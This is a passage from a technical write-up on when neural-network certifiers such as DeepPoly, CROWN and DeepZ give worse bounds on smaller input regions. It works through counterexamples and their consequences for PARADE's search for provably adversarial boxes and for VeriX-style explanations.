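$$\gamma(a) \subseteq \gamma(a') \quad \text{implies} \quad \gamma(f^{\#}(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^{\#}(a')).$$

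If every transformer in an analysis is monotone and the description of $X$ starts inside the description of $Y$, it stays inside up to the output, so the certifier is bound-monotone.

Cousot and Cousot (1992), in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks*, describe an ideal case in which monotone transformers come for free. Suppose every set of values $c$ has a best description $\alpha(c)$, one that is at least as precise as every other correct description. The best possible transformer takes the set that $a$ stands for, applies the real operation $f$ to all of it, and describes the result:

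$$f^{\#}(a) = \alpha\bigl(f(\gamma(a))\bigr).$$

Each of the three steps preserves inclusion, so the transformer is monotone. This argument applies to boxes because every bounded set has a smallest box containing it. The interval rules for affine and ReLU layers are the best transformers for boxes, which gives a second proof that interval arithmetic is monotone.

Even in this theory, monotonicity makes soundness easier to prove but isn't required for it. A transformer is sound if it turns every correct description of a set into a correct description of the result. If $f^{\#}$ is monotone, checking the best description of each set is enough, because any other correct description is larger and so gives a result at least as large. If $f^{\#}$ isn't monotone, the proof has to cover every description, as DeepPoly's soundness proof does.

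Monotone transformers matter more for programs with loops. An analyser applies the transformer for the loop body repeatedly until the description stops growing. It can force this with a widening, an operation that deliberately enlarges the description. Cousot and Cousot show that another pass through the loop would not enlarge the final description, whether or not the transformer is monotone. If the transformer is monotone and each step enlarges the description as little as possible, the analyser ends with the smallest description with this property. A feed-forward network has no loops, so DeepPoly does not need this result.

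The ideal case fails when a set has no best description. Cousot and Cousot give the example of a sphere, which has no smallest polyhedron around it because cutting off another corner always gives a tighter one. They suggest that an analysis can then choose one of the correct descriptions, preferably one that no other improves on. DeepPoly makes such a choice at every unstable ReLU, between the lower lines $0$ and $y$. It applies its area rule to each region separately, so its choice on a subregion need not match its choice on the whole region.

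## Why DeepPoly's bounds can get worse on a smaller region

Even with a single ReLU, DeepPoly can prove a property on one region and fail to prove it on a smaller region inside it. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ never outputs less than 0.5. Suppose we use DeepPoly to try to prove that the output is positive, first on $Y = [-3, 2]$ and then on the smaller region $X = [-1, 2]$.

On $Y$, the negative side of the interval is longer than the positive side, so DeepPoly picks a lower bound with slope 0. The certification objective is then the constant 0.5, so the proof succeeds. On $X$, the positive side is longer, so DeepPoly picks slope 1. The objective becomes $x + 0.5$, which is $-0.5$ at $x = -1$, so the proof fails.

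Boetius and colleagues use the same two intervals, without the added 0.5, to show that CROWN is not inclusion isotonic. Its lower bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 on $[-3, 2]$ but $-1$ on the smaller interval $[-1, 2]$.

Moving the left end of the interval gradually shows where the loss occurs. On $[-a, 2]$, DeepPoly's certified lower bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ is

$$b = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } a \ge 2 \\ 0.5 - a & \text{if } 0 \le a < 2 . \end{cases}$$

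As $a$ decreases from 3, the bound stays at 0.5 until $a = 2$, drops abruptly to almost $-1.5$, and then rises back to 0.5. DeepPoly proves the property when $a \ge 2$, fails when $0.5 \le a < 2$, and succeeds again when $a < 0.5$. It is not verdict-monotone, so it can't be bound-monotone or objective-monotonic either.

Upper bounds can get worse in the same way. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the upper bound on a network's output also depends on the lower slopes, because back-substitution uses the lower line of any neuron whose coefficient is negative. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the upper bound rises from 1 on $Y$ to 2 on $X$.

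### Clamping ReLU outputs at zero

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a tool could report 0 in place of any negative lower bound for one. If it also computed interval bounds and kept the better result, as Tang suggests, it would get 0.5 on both regions.

This repair fails on a slightly larger network that computes the same function on $Y$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+3.5).$$

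The inputs to the last two ReLUs are positive throughout $Y$, so DeepPoly treats both ReLUs exactly, and the difference between their outputs is 0.5. The next table gives the lower bounds.

| Region | DeepPoly | Intervals | Better of the two | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-3, 2]$ | $0.5$ | $-4.5$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| $[-1, 2]$ | $-0.5$ | $-2.5$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ |

Interval arithmetic uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0$ but loses the relation between the other two terms. Back-substitution keeps that relation but replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$. To get 0.5 on the smaller region, a certifier would have to choose slope 0, which replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with 0 and still cancels the other terms.

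### The opposite switch

Always choosing slope 0 would not reliably improve the bounds, because switching from slope 1 to slope 0 can also make them worse. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.9x$ has a true minimum of 0 at $x = 0$. A ReLU network can represent the linear term exactly on the regions below, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - 2 = x$ whenever $x \ge -2$.

On $[-2, 3]$, DeepPoly picks slope 1. The relaxed objective is $x - 0.9x = 0.1x$, so the certified lower bound is $-0.2$, reached at $x = -2$. On $[-2, 1]$, DeepPoly picks slope 0. The relaxed objective is then $-0.9x$, and the bound falls to $-0.9$, reached at $x = 1$. Keeping slope 1 would have given $-0.2$ again. If we add 0.5 to the output, DeepPoly proves the output positive on the larger region but not on the smaller one.

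### The area rule ignores the objective

The area rule treats each unstable neuron independently, as *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) notes, so its choice of lines does not depend on how they will be used to bound the margin.

In the first example, the rule reduces the enclosure's area, as its designers intended. The area is 5 on $[-3, 2]$ and 1.5 on $[-1, 2]$, where keeping the old lines would have given 4.2. But the margin depends only on the lower line, and its minimum is at $x = -1$, where the new line is worse. The area that slope 1 removes is on the positive side, where it does not affect this minimum.

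The upper line does not cause the worse bounds. It is a chord of the ReLU's graph and, as shown for the triangle relaxation, it never rises when the interval shrinks. On $[-1, 2]$, for instance, the old upper line $0.4x + 1.2$ and the new one, $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac23$, meet at the right end, but at the left end the old line is at 0.8 and the new one is at 0.

For a neuron in the first layer, DeepPoly picks slope 1 exactly when the neuron is active at the centre of the input box. The rule picks slope 1 when $u > |l|$, or equivalently when $u + l > 0$. The neuron's input $y$ is an affine function of the network's input, so over a box with centre $c$, its extremes $u$ and $l$ lie equally far above and below $y(c)$. Therefore $u + l = 2y(c)$, which is positive exactly when the neuron is active at $c$. Shrinking a box around a fixed centre thus never switches a first-layer slope. In the first example,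 the slope switches because the centre moves from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and crosses the neuron's threshold at 0.

### Fixed slopes restore monotonicity

If the lower slopes did not depend on the region, a smaller region could never give a worse bound. The proof is short for a network with one hidden layer. Write the margin as

$$m(x) = v + \sum_j c_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_j), \qquad y_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j ,$$

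and give each neuron a slope $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1, which the certifier uses on every region where that neuron is unstable. The claim is that if $X \subseteq Y$, then

$$L^X(x) \ge L^Y(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

The pre-activation bounds are the exact minimum and maximum of $y_j$, so each neuron's interval for $X$ lies inside its interval for $Y$. We can compare the two objectives one neuron at a time.

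- If $c_j$ is positive, the objective uses the lower line. A neuron that is unstable on both regions has the same line, $\lambda_j y_j$, in both objectives. If it is unstable on $Y$ but stable on $X$, the new objective uses the exact value of the ReLU, which is at least $\lambda_j y_j$.
- If $c_j$ is negative, the objective uses the upper line. The new line is either a lower chord or the exact value, and multiplying by a negative coefficient turns a lower value into a higher contribution.

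A neuron that is stable on $Y$ stays stable on $X$, and both objectives treat it exactly. No term gets smaller, which proves the claim. Taking the minima of both objectives over $X$ shows that the certifier is objective-monotonic, and therefore bound-monotone.

By the same comparison, DeepPoly's bound on such a network can fall when the region shrinks only if some neuron with a positive coefficient is unstable on both regions and changes slope between them. First-layer slopes never change between boxes with the same centre, so DeepPoly is monotone on such boxes if the network has one hidden layer.

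A second hidden layer removes this protection. Take

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2.5\bigr) + 0.25$$

on $[-3, 3]$ and $[-1, 1]$. On the large region, DeepPoly bounds the outer ReLU's input between $-4.5$ and $3.5$, picks slope 0 and gets a certified lower bound of 0.25. On the small region, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is always 0, so the outer ReLU's input is exactly $x + 0.5$, with bounds $-0.5$ and $1.5$. DeepPoly switches to slope 1 and its bound falls to $-0.25$. This matters for certified radii, which come from boxes or balls with a common centre.

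### The proof for deeper networks

The fixed-slope result extends to any number of layers under one condition. For a region $R$ and an input $x$ in it, let $S^R(x)$ be the set of all combinations of neuron values that satisfy the linear bounds for $R$ when the input is $x$. We call these the relaxed values. They include the values the network computes for $x$, and usually many others.

The condition is that whenever some combination in $S^R(x)$ gives a ReLU the input $y$, that $y$ lies between the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$ that the certifier used to build the ReLU's two lines. The comparison between old and new lines holds only inside this interval, and the lower line may cross above the upper one outside it.

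Suppose the condition holds for $X$ and $Y$, and that $X \subseteq Y$. We can show layer by layer that $S^X(x) \subseteq S^Y(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$.

1. Assume that this is true up to some layer. The weighted sums entering the next ReLUs then have no relaxed values on $X$ that they lack on $Y$. DeepPoly's pre-activation bounds are the extremes of these relaxed values, so the new bounds lie inside the old ones.
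2. Between the new pre-activation bounds, the new lines lie on or between the old lines, as in the one-layer proof. The relaxed inputs for $X$ all fall in this interval, so every ReLU output that the new lines allow was already possible under the old ones. The inclusion therefore holds one layer further on.
3. At the output, back-substitution returns the smallest margin over $S^X(x)$. It does so because each replacement sets a neuron to a value that both of its lines permit. A minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so $L^X(x) \ge L^Y(x)$.

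DeepPoly meets the condition because it computes pre-activation bounds by back-substitution through the same lines it later uses for the margin. Singh and colleagues state a version of this condition when they require the stored numeric bounds to contain every value the linear bounds allow. They give efficiency as the reason, but this proof also depends on that requirement.

Mixing in interval bounds can break both the condition and monotonicity. One example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + t)$ with inputs $x$ and $t$, where the slopes are fixed at 1 for the inner ReLU and 0 for the outer one. In both regions, $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, while $t$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$ in $Y$ and $[0, 1]$ in $X$.

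On $Y$, the outer ReLU is unstable, so its lower line is 0 and the certified lower bound is 0. On $X$, interval arithmetic shows that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + t$ is never negative, so the certifier replaces the outer ReLU with its input, which is exact. Back-substitution then replaces the inner ReLU with $x$, and the objective becomes $x + t$, whose minimum, $-1$, is the certified lower bound. With back-substitution alone, the certifier would have computed a looser pre-activation bound of $-1$, treated the outer ReLU as unstable, and certified 0 again.

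A tighter intermediate bound has made the final bound worse. At $x = -1$ and $t = 0$, the relaxed input to the outer ReLU is $-1$, which lies outside the interval bounds $[0, 2]$. Clamping the final output at 0 would hide the loss here, but adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+3.5)$ to the output makes the loss visible again, as before. The example also works if a certifier uses slope 0 at the inner ReLU to compute the pre-activation bounds and slope 1 at the same ReLU to bound the margin.

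Fixing every slope at 0 avoids the problem. The relaxed output of an unstable ReLU then lies between 0 and $u$, as in interval arithmetic, so relaxed values also stay inside interval bounds. Such a certifier is monotone with pre-activation bounds from either method, but its bounds can be looser. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.9x$ on $[-2, 3]$, slope 0 gives a lower bound of $-2.7$, compared with $-0.2$ for slope 1.

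### Optimised slopes

α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) writes its goal as a maximum over slopes of a minimum over inputs. In the notation used here, with $L^X_\alpha$ for the objective that slopes $\alpha$ give on $X$, the best bound is

$$b^*(X) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\; \min_{x \in X} L^X_\alpha(x) .$$

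Perfect optimisation makes this bound monotone. Let $\alpha_Y$ be the best slopes for $Y$. They are also available on $X$, where the fixed-slope result says they do at least as well:

$$b^*(X) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in X} L^X_{\alpha_Y}(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in Y} L^Y_{\alpha_Y}(x) = b^*(Y).$$

This argument applies to certifiers that use one set of slopes for both the pre-activation bounds and the margin. If a certifier optimises each pre-activation bound with its own slopes, the argument about the triangle relaxation applies instead, as long as every optimisation reaches its best value.

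Real runs take a limited number of gradient steps, so the guarantee no longer holds. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ on $[-1, 2]$, slope $\alpha$ gives the lower bound $0.5 - \alpha$. Suppose the search starts from DeepPoly's slope of 1 and each step lowers the slope by 0.1. The bound is 0 after five steps, and the proof succeeds only at the sixth. On $[-3, 2]$, the search starts at slope 0 and succeeds without any steps. A tool that stops after five steps would therefore prove the property on the larger region but not on the smaller one.

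More steps solve the problem here because the bound has no suboptimal local maxima. With several layers, the objective contains products of slopes, and changing a slope also changes later pre-activation bounds, so gradient ascent may converge to suboptimal slopes. Under the same condition as before, the bound on $X$ would be no worse than the bound on $Y$ if the search on $X$ started from the slopes found on $Y$ and kept the best bound it found.

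### Zonotopes

DeepZ's slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ changes continuously with the region instead of jumping between two values, but this does not make its bounds monotone.

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.25x$ shows how a bound can get worse on a smaller region. On $[-3, 1]$, DeepZ's lower line for the ReLU is $x/4$, which cancels the linear term and gives a lower bound of 0, the true minimum. On $[-1, 1]$, the lower line is $x/2$, so subtracting $0.25x$ leaves $x/4$, and the bound falls to $-0.25$. If we add 0.1 to the output, DeepZ can prove that the output is positive on $[-3, 1]$ but not on $[-1, 1]$.

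For intervals $[-a, 1]$ with $a$ between 0 and 3, the bound is

$$\frac{a}{4} - \frac{a}{1+a} .$$

It declines smoothly from 0 at $a = 3$ to its lowest value, $-0.25$, at $a = 1$, then returns to 0 as $a$ shrinks to 0. DeepPoly's bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ also falls and recovers, but it falls in a single jump.

The two certifiers fail on different examples. The table gives the certified lower bounds on the larger region first, then on the smaller region.

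| Network | Regions | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ | $[-3,2]$, then $[-1,2]$ | $0.5$, then $-0.5$ | $-0.70$, then $-0.17$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.9x$ | $[-2,3]$, then $[-2,1]$ | $-0.2$, then $-0.9$ | $-0.90$, then $-0.57$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.25x$ | $[-3,1]$, then $[-1,1]$ | $-0.25$, then $-0.25$ | $0$, then $-0.25$ |

A zonotope certifier would be monotone on networks with one hidden layer if it held $\lambda$ fixed. Its upper line would need to be $\lambda y + \max(-\lambda l, (1-\lambda)u)$ to stay above the ReLU at both ends of the interval. This line can only move down as the interval shrinks, and the lower line $\lambda y$ does not move.

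### Sigmoid and tanh

The proof for deep networks uses only the fact that, on the smaller interval, the ReLU's new lines lie on or between the old ones. It therefore covers any activation function whose lines have this property, including sigmoid and tanh under DeepPoly's rule.

When $l \le 0$, DeepPoly's lower line starts at the left end of the curve and has the smaller of the curve's slopes at $l$ and $u$. A sigmoid is steepest at 0 and flattens out on both sides, so this is the curve's smallest slope on the interval, and shrinking the interval never lowers it. The new line also starts on the curve, at or above the old line, so it stays at or above the old line across the new interval. If the new interval is entirely positive, DeepPoly uses the chord as the lower line instead. The old line is at or below the curve at both ends of the chord, so it is at or below the chord between them. By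 symmetry, the upper line never rises. In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly is therefore objective-monotonic on sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth, although it is not on ReLU networks.

Certifiers that use movable tangent points do not have this property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes such bounds for sine, with tangent lines that depend on $l$ and $u$ when the interval spans convex and concave parts. Suppose a certifier bounds the sigmoid from below on negative intervals by its tangent at the interval's midpoint. For $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) - 0.105x$ on $[-4, 0]$, it uses the tangent at $-2$ and gets a lower bound of 0.329, which is essentially exact. On $[-2, 0]$, it moves the tangent to $-1$ and the bound falls to 0.282. The new tangent fits better near $-1$ but worse at $-2$, where this function has its minimum.

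### Conflicting statements about CROWN

Boetius and colleagues discuss monotonicity because they want to prove that CROWN's bounds become exact as boxes shrink to points. Moore's theorems would give this directly if CROWN were inclusion isotonic, but the single-ReLU example shows that it is not. The proof therefore encloses CROWN's bounds in those of the cruder isotonic method described earlier. For a single ReLU on $[-3, 2]$, the cruder lower bound is $-3$, so CROWN's lower bound on any subinterval is at least $-3$. It is in fact always above $-2$, because CROWN uses slope 1 only when the subinterval's positive side is longer than its negative side, and the positive side is at most 2 long.

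In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use CROWN to bound the output of a neural network that controls a physical system. In a remark without proof, they state the opposite, that a smaller input interval gives tighter linear bounds on each activation function and therefore tighter bounds on the whole network.

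The first half of the remark is true of ReLUs if tighter means a smaller area. The area of CROWN's enclosure is

$$\tfrac12 \min(u, |l|)\,(u - l),$$

and neither factor can grow when the interval shrinks. But the second half does not follow, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-3, 2]$ and $[-1, 2]$ shows. To draw that conclusion, we need the new lines to lie on or between the old ones, which CROWN's choice of slopes does not guarantee.

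An added assumption would make the remark true. Fixed slopes are enough if the pre-activation bounds come from back-substitution through the same lines. But Jafarpour and colleagues also allow pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic, and the example with $x$ and $t$ shows that arbitrary fixed slopes are not enough in that case. Slope 0 at every unstable neuron would be enough with either way of computing the bounds.

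Related papers from the same group are more careful. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) says that composed interval bounds are monotone if the bounds they are built from are monotone, an assumption that CROWN's ReLU lines violate. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* defines monotonicity as an extra property that valid bounds may or may not have, and claims only that the bounds it constructs from CROWN are valid. Its proof that the method encloses every state the controlled system can reach does not need these bounds to be monotone, because it compares them with the tightest possible interval bounds, which are always monotone.

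### How often the bounds get worse

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often DeepPoly's bounds get worse on a smaller region. Dimitrov and colleagues say that objective-monotonicity usually holds in practice, but they give no failure rate and do not say which networks or regions they compared. Boetius and colleagues give a single counterexample and do not discuss how often such cases occur.

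A calculation for one neuron gives a rough idea of how often the bound gets worse. Suppose the input interval of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shrinks from $[-a, b]$ to $[-a', b']$, where $a$ and $b$ are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, $a'$ uniformly from 0 to $a$, and $b'$ uniformly from 0 to $b$. DeepPoly's bound gets worse when the slope changes from 0 to 1, which means $b \le a$ and $b' > a'$. For given $a$ and $b$ with $b \le a$, the probability that $b' > a'$ is $b/(2a)$. Averaging over all $a$ and $b$ gives a failure rate of 1 in 8.

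On this network, DeepZ violates objective-monotonicity whenever the negative side loses a larger share of its length than the positive side does, which by symmetry is half of all cases. However, its certified lower bound never falls. Whether violations are rare therefore depends on both the certifier and the kind of monotonicity.

These one-neuron rates are compatible with what Dimitrov and colleagues say about DeepPoly, but they do not carry over to trained networks. A large network has neurons with positive and negative coefficients, and the gain from lower chords and newly stable neurons can outweigh the loss from a few slope switches. How the region shrinks also matters, because first-layer slopes can switch only if the centre of the box moves.

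## Searching for the largest region that can be certified

In many applications, nobody knows the right input region in advance, so a search procedure looks for the largest region that a certifier can verify. *LEVIS* (2024) does this for regions where every input gives an acceptable output. Such a search runs the certifier on many nested regions, so it matters whether the bounds improve as the region shrinks.

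*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* introduced both objective-monotonicity and PARADE, a procedure that searches for boxes in which the network gives every input the same wrong class. An attack normally produces a single adversarial example, which a defence can often undo by slightly changing the input, but a whole box of them is harder to undo.

Dimitrov and colleagues wanted proofs because sampling can give misleading results. They used an earlier sampling-based method to find 24 regions of transformed MNIST images in which, on average, 95.5% of samples were adversarial. They then sampled a small box inside each region, at the corner nearest the original image. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the samples were adversarial, and in nine of those 14, none were.

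The calculation is the same as for robustness, except that the margins are those of the wrong class over every other class.

### How PARADE shrinks a box

Call the boxes $B_0, B_1, B_2, \dots$ and let $L_i$ be the certification objective that the certifier computes for $B_i$. The error $e_i$ is the distance by which the certified lower bound falls short of zero:

$$e_i = -\min_{x \in B_i} L_i(x).$$

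PARADE works as follows:

1. Run attacks and fit the box $B_0$ around the adversarial examples they find. For changes in pixel intensity, Dimitrov and colleagues used 5,000 examples per box.
2. Run the certifier on the current box. If the error is zero or less, return the box.
3. Otherwise, choose a level $p = c\,e_i$, where $c$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. If $p$ is below a small threshold, set it to 0.
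4. Find a large box $B_{i+1}$ inside $B_i$ on which the objective $L_i$ never falls below $-p$. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 is a linear program. Write the objective as $L_i(x) = a \cdot x + b$, and let the old box range from $l_j$ to $u_j$ in coordinate $j$. The unknowns are the ends $l'_j$ and $u'_j$ of the new box:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j (u'_j - l'_j)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad b + \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j\, l'_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j\, u'_j \;\ge\; -p, \qquad l_j \le l'_j \le u'_j \le u_j .$$

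The left side of the first constraint is the minimum of $L_i$ over the new box. The program maximises the total width rather than the volume because the volume is not a linear function of the interval endpoints.

Removing one unit of width from coordinate $j$ raises the minimum by $|a_j|$, so the optimal solution to this program is to shrink the coordinate with the largest $|a_j|$ first, down to a single value if necessary, and then the next largest. This explains why, as Dimitrov and colleagues observe, a few pixels in the resulting boxes can take only one value while most keep a wide range. The program has no solution if $L_i$ is below $-p$ everywhere on the old box.

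Rotations, scalings and similar transformations have only three or four parameters, and fixing one parameter would remove a whole kind of transformation. For these transformations, PARADE uses gradient ascent to maximise the logarithm of the region's volume, which favours roughly equal widths.

The parameter $c$ controls how much PARADE shrinks the box in each round. At $c = 0$, it immediately cuts the box down to where the old objective is non-negative. Dimitrov and colleagues consider this too greedy, because they expect the certifier to be more precise on a smaller box and so it might certify one on which the old objective is still negative in places. With $c$ close to 1, each round removes little, so the search takes more certifier runs but can stop at a larger box.

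### The convergence theorem

Dimitrov and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially fast if the certifier is objective-monotonic. The proof takes one line:

$$-e_i \;=\; \min_{x \in B_i} L_i(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in B_i} L_{i-1}(x) \;\ge\; -c\,e_{i-1}.$$

The first inequality is objective-monotonicity, and the second is the constraint in the linear program. So $e_i \le c\,e_{i-1}$, and after $i$ rounds

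$$e_i \le c^i e_0 .$$

This does not guarantee a proof in finitely many rounds. The right side stays above zero for every $i$ (unless $c = 0$), so the theorem allows a search that comes ever closer to a proof without finding one. The threshold in step 3 prevents this, because once PARADE sets the level to 0, the same argument gives an error of at most 0 on the next box. For example, with $c = 0.65$, a first error of 100 and a threshold of 0.1, this takes at most 17 rounds.

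The theorem also guarantees nothing about the size of the final box, which could be a single point. It assumes that the linear program always has a solution.

### A search that loses a third of the region

DeepPoly is not objective-monotonic, and one ReLU is enough to make PARADE stop at a box that is too small. Take the margin

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1x + 0.1 \quad\text{on } [-3, 2],$$

and set $c = 0$. The margin is non-negative exactly on $[-1, 2]$, which has width 3.

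On $[-3, 2]$, DeepPoly picks slope 0, so the objective is $0.1x + 0.1$ and the certified lower bound is $-0.2$. PARADE keeps the part of the interval where this objective is non-negative, which is $[-1, 2]$. This is the right answer, and the objective computed on $[-3, 2]$ already proves it.

But PARADE then runs DeepPoly again. On $[-1, 2]$ the positive side is longer, so DeepPoly switches to slope 1. The objective becomes $1.1x + 0.1$, and the bound falls to $-1$. PARADE shrinks the interval once more, to $[-\tfrac{1}{11}, 2]$, where the new objective is non-negative. A third run of DeepPoly confirms this interval, and the search ends with an interval of width 2.09.

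A more cautious choice of $c$ does not help. With $c = 0.65$, the first two rounds shrink the interval to $[-2.3, 2]$ and then to $[-1.845, 2]$. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.13 and then jumps to 1.93, although the theorem would limit it to 0.0845. From then on DeepPoly always uses slope 1, so it can't certify any interval $[-a, 2]$ with $a$ above $\tfrac{1}{11}$. The widest interval inside $[-3, 2]$ that a fresh run of DeepPoly can certify has width 2.09.

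### Keeping the old objective as a certificate

Keeping the old objective avoids this problem, because it is still valid on the smaller box. If its minimum there is non-negative, the smaller box is certified without a new run. Checking this takes one multiplication per input coordinate, far less computation than running the certifier.

A certificate has to include the interval on which DeepPoly produced the objective, as well as the interval it proves, so that others can check the result later. In the example, DeepPoly produced the objective on $[-3, 2]$. Someone who ran it on $[-1, 2]$ instead would get $-1$, which would seem to refute the claim.

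Dimitrov and colleagues point out that level 0 yields a provable region, but their algorithm returns a box only after a fresh run has certified it. When the network has more than two classes, PARADE keeps only the objective with the lowest minimum. That objective belongs to one rival class, so keeping it nonnegative does not certify the region against the others. For example, suppose the margins over two rivals are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the box is the square $[-1, 1]^2$. If PARADE shrinks the square until $x_1 \ge 0$, the margin over the second rival is still $-1$ in places.

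So for each rival, a search has to keep an objective and add one constraint to the linear program. In the example, this gives the correct square $[0, 1]^2$ in a single round. Different rivals can use objectives from different rounds, since all the objectives are valid on the current box.

This change also removes the need for objective-monotonicity. Suppose the search keeps, for each rival, whichever old or new objective has the highest minimum on the current box. If the linear program constrains each of these objectives to stay above $-c$ times its current error, the error after each round is at most $c$ times what it was before. This holds for any sound certifier that produces linear objectives, as long as the program has a solution.

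### What PARADE found on trained networks

Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with uniform shrinking, which moves every side of the box inwards by the same amount and finds that amount by binary search. Both methods used DeepPoly. Each case paired a test image with a wrong class that the attacks could reach, and a method succeeded if its certified box contained more than 1,000 images. The table gives the median number of images per box.

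| Network | Neurons | Cases | Uniform: successes | Uniform: images | PARADE: successes | PARADE: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 41 | $10^{24}$ | 53 | $10^{121}$ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 31 | $10^{339}$ | 32 | $10^{494}$ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 15 | $10^{9}$ | 28 | $10^{137}$ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 28 | $10^{360}$ | 44 | $10^{486}$ |
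| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 26 | $10^{380}$ | 36 | $10^{573}$ |

PARADE failed in one case out of 194, where the initial box itself held fewer than 1,000 images. Uniform shrinking failed in 53. PARADE was also faster, taking about two minutes per box on the large CIFAR-10 network, while uniform shrinking averaged 32 minutes on the large MNIST network.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so $10^{573}$ images correspond to a geometric mean of only about 1.5 possible settings per value. The attacks on that network could use up to five settings per value.

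Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Chen Liu and colleagues' older method for finding certified boxes and compared it with PARADE on another fully connected MNIST network, starting both searches from the same boxes. In about 200 seconds per box, PARADE succeeded in all 84 cases, with a median size of $10^{184}$. The older method succeeded in 76, with a median of $10^{46}$.

For geometric transformations, the baseline split the initial region into more pieces and certified those it could, without shrinking any of them. Over nine combinations of network and transformation, PARADE succeeded in 356 of 392 cases and the baseline in 33. PARADE usually took a similar amount of time or less.

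One of these combinations pairs scaling by up to 20% with shifts of up to one pixel on the large MNIST network, and it shows the effect of $c$. There were 46 cases. The sizes are lower bounds on the median number of images.

| $c$ | Successes | Images, at least | Average time | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | $10^{59}$ | 264 s | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 36 | $10^{52}$ | 333 s | 2.9 |
| 0.65 | 42 | $10^{64}$ | 441 s | 4.5 |
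| 0.75 | 44 | $10^{67}$ | 585 s | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 44 | $10^{113}$ | 871 s | 10.6 |

These figures give some indirect evidence about monotonicity. At $c = 0.85$, the theorem alone guarantees only that the error has fallen to 18% of its first value after 10.6 rounds, but the average search had finished by then. So fresh runs of the certifier must often have given better bounds than the old objective, unless the threshold in step 3 ended most of the searches. The low success rate at small $c$ fits the view that cutting straight to the old objective's non-negative part is too greedy, but a search that kept its old objectives might have succeeded in some of those cases.

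PARADE at first did not converge on two of the MNIST networks, the fully connected one and the large convolutional one. The certifier's error on the initial boxes was above 1,000. Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that imprecision had built up over the many layers and neurons. They used uniform shrinking to bring the error below 100 and started PARADE from there.

The theorem doesn't predict this failure, because under its assumptions a tenfold larger error only adds a fixed number of rounds. Either one of the assumptions failed or the search reached its limit on rounds. DeepPoly may have violated objective-monotonicity on these very large boxes, or the objective may have been so low that the linear program had no solution. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

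PARADE can also enlarge the final box into a polytope. It starts again from $B_0$ and cuts pieces off with linear constraints, each shifted so that it leaves the certified box intact. Constraints from the certification objectives alone soon stopped making progress because the objectives hardly changed between rounds, so Dimitrov and colleagues added constraints from the bounds on every unstable neuron. To save time, they computed new pre-activation bounds only for neurons that were unstable on $B_0$ and kept the old bounds for the rest. The old bounds, like old objectives, remain sound because every later region lies inside $B_0$.

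### Freeing one input feature at a time

Other searches start with a small region and enlarge it. The main example is the search for formal explanations. An explanation of a classification is a set of input features, such as pixels, such that fixing their values guarantees the same class however the other features vary within $\varepsilon$. The fewer features the explanation fixes, the larger the region on which a verifier has to prove robustness.

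*VeriX* (2022) and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) use the same basic algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, using a verifier to check at each step whether the class can still change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes the feature again and never retries it.

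A single pass over the features is enough if the verifier is complete. If freeing feature $j$ lets the class change, the input that changes it is still in the region when other features are freed later, so a second test of $j$ would fail too. Huang and Marques-Silva build their algorithms on this monotonicity. The pass gives a minimal explanation, meaning that freeing any one of its features would let the class change.

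An explanation found with an incomplete certifier is still sufficient, because every successful test is a proof. *VeriX* demonstrates this with DeepPoly on an MNIST network with about 51,000 ReLUs, where a test took 2.3 seconds and a whole explanation took about half an hour. The paper's proof that explanations are minimal doesn't apply when the certifier is incomplete, so they may be larger than necessary.

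They can be larger than necessary even by DeepPoly's own standard. Consider the margin

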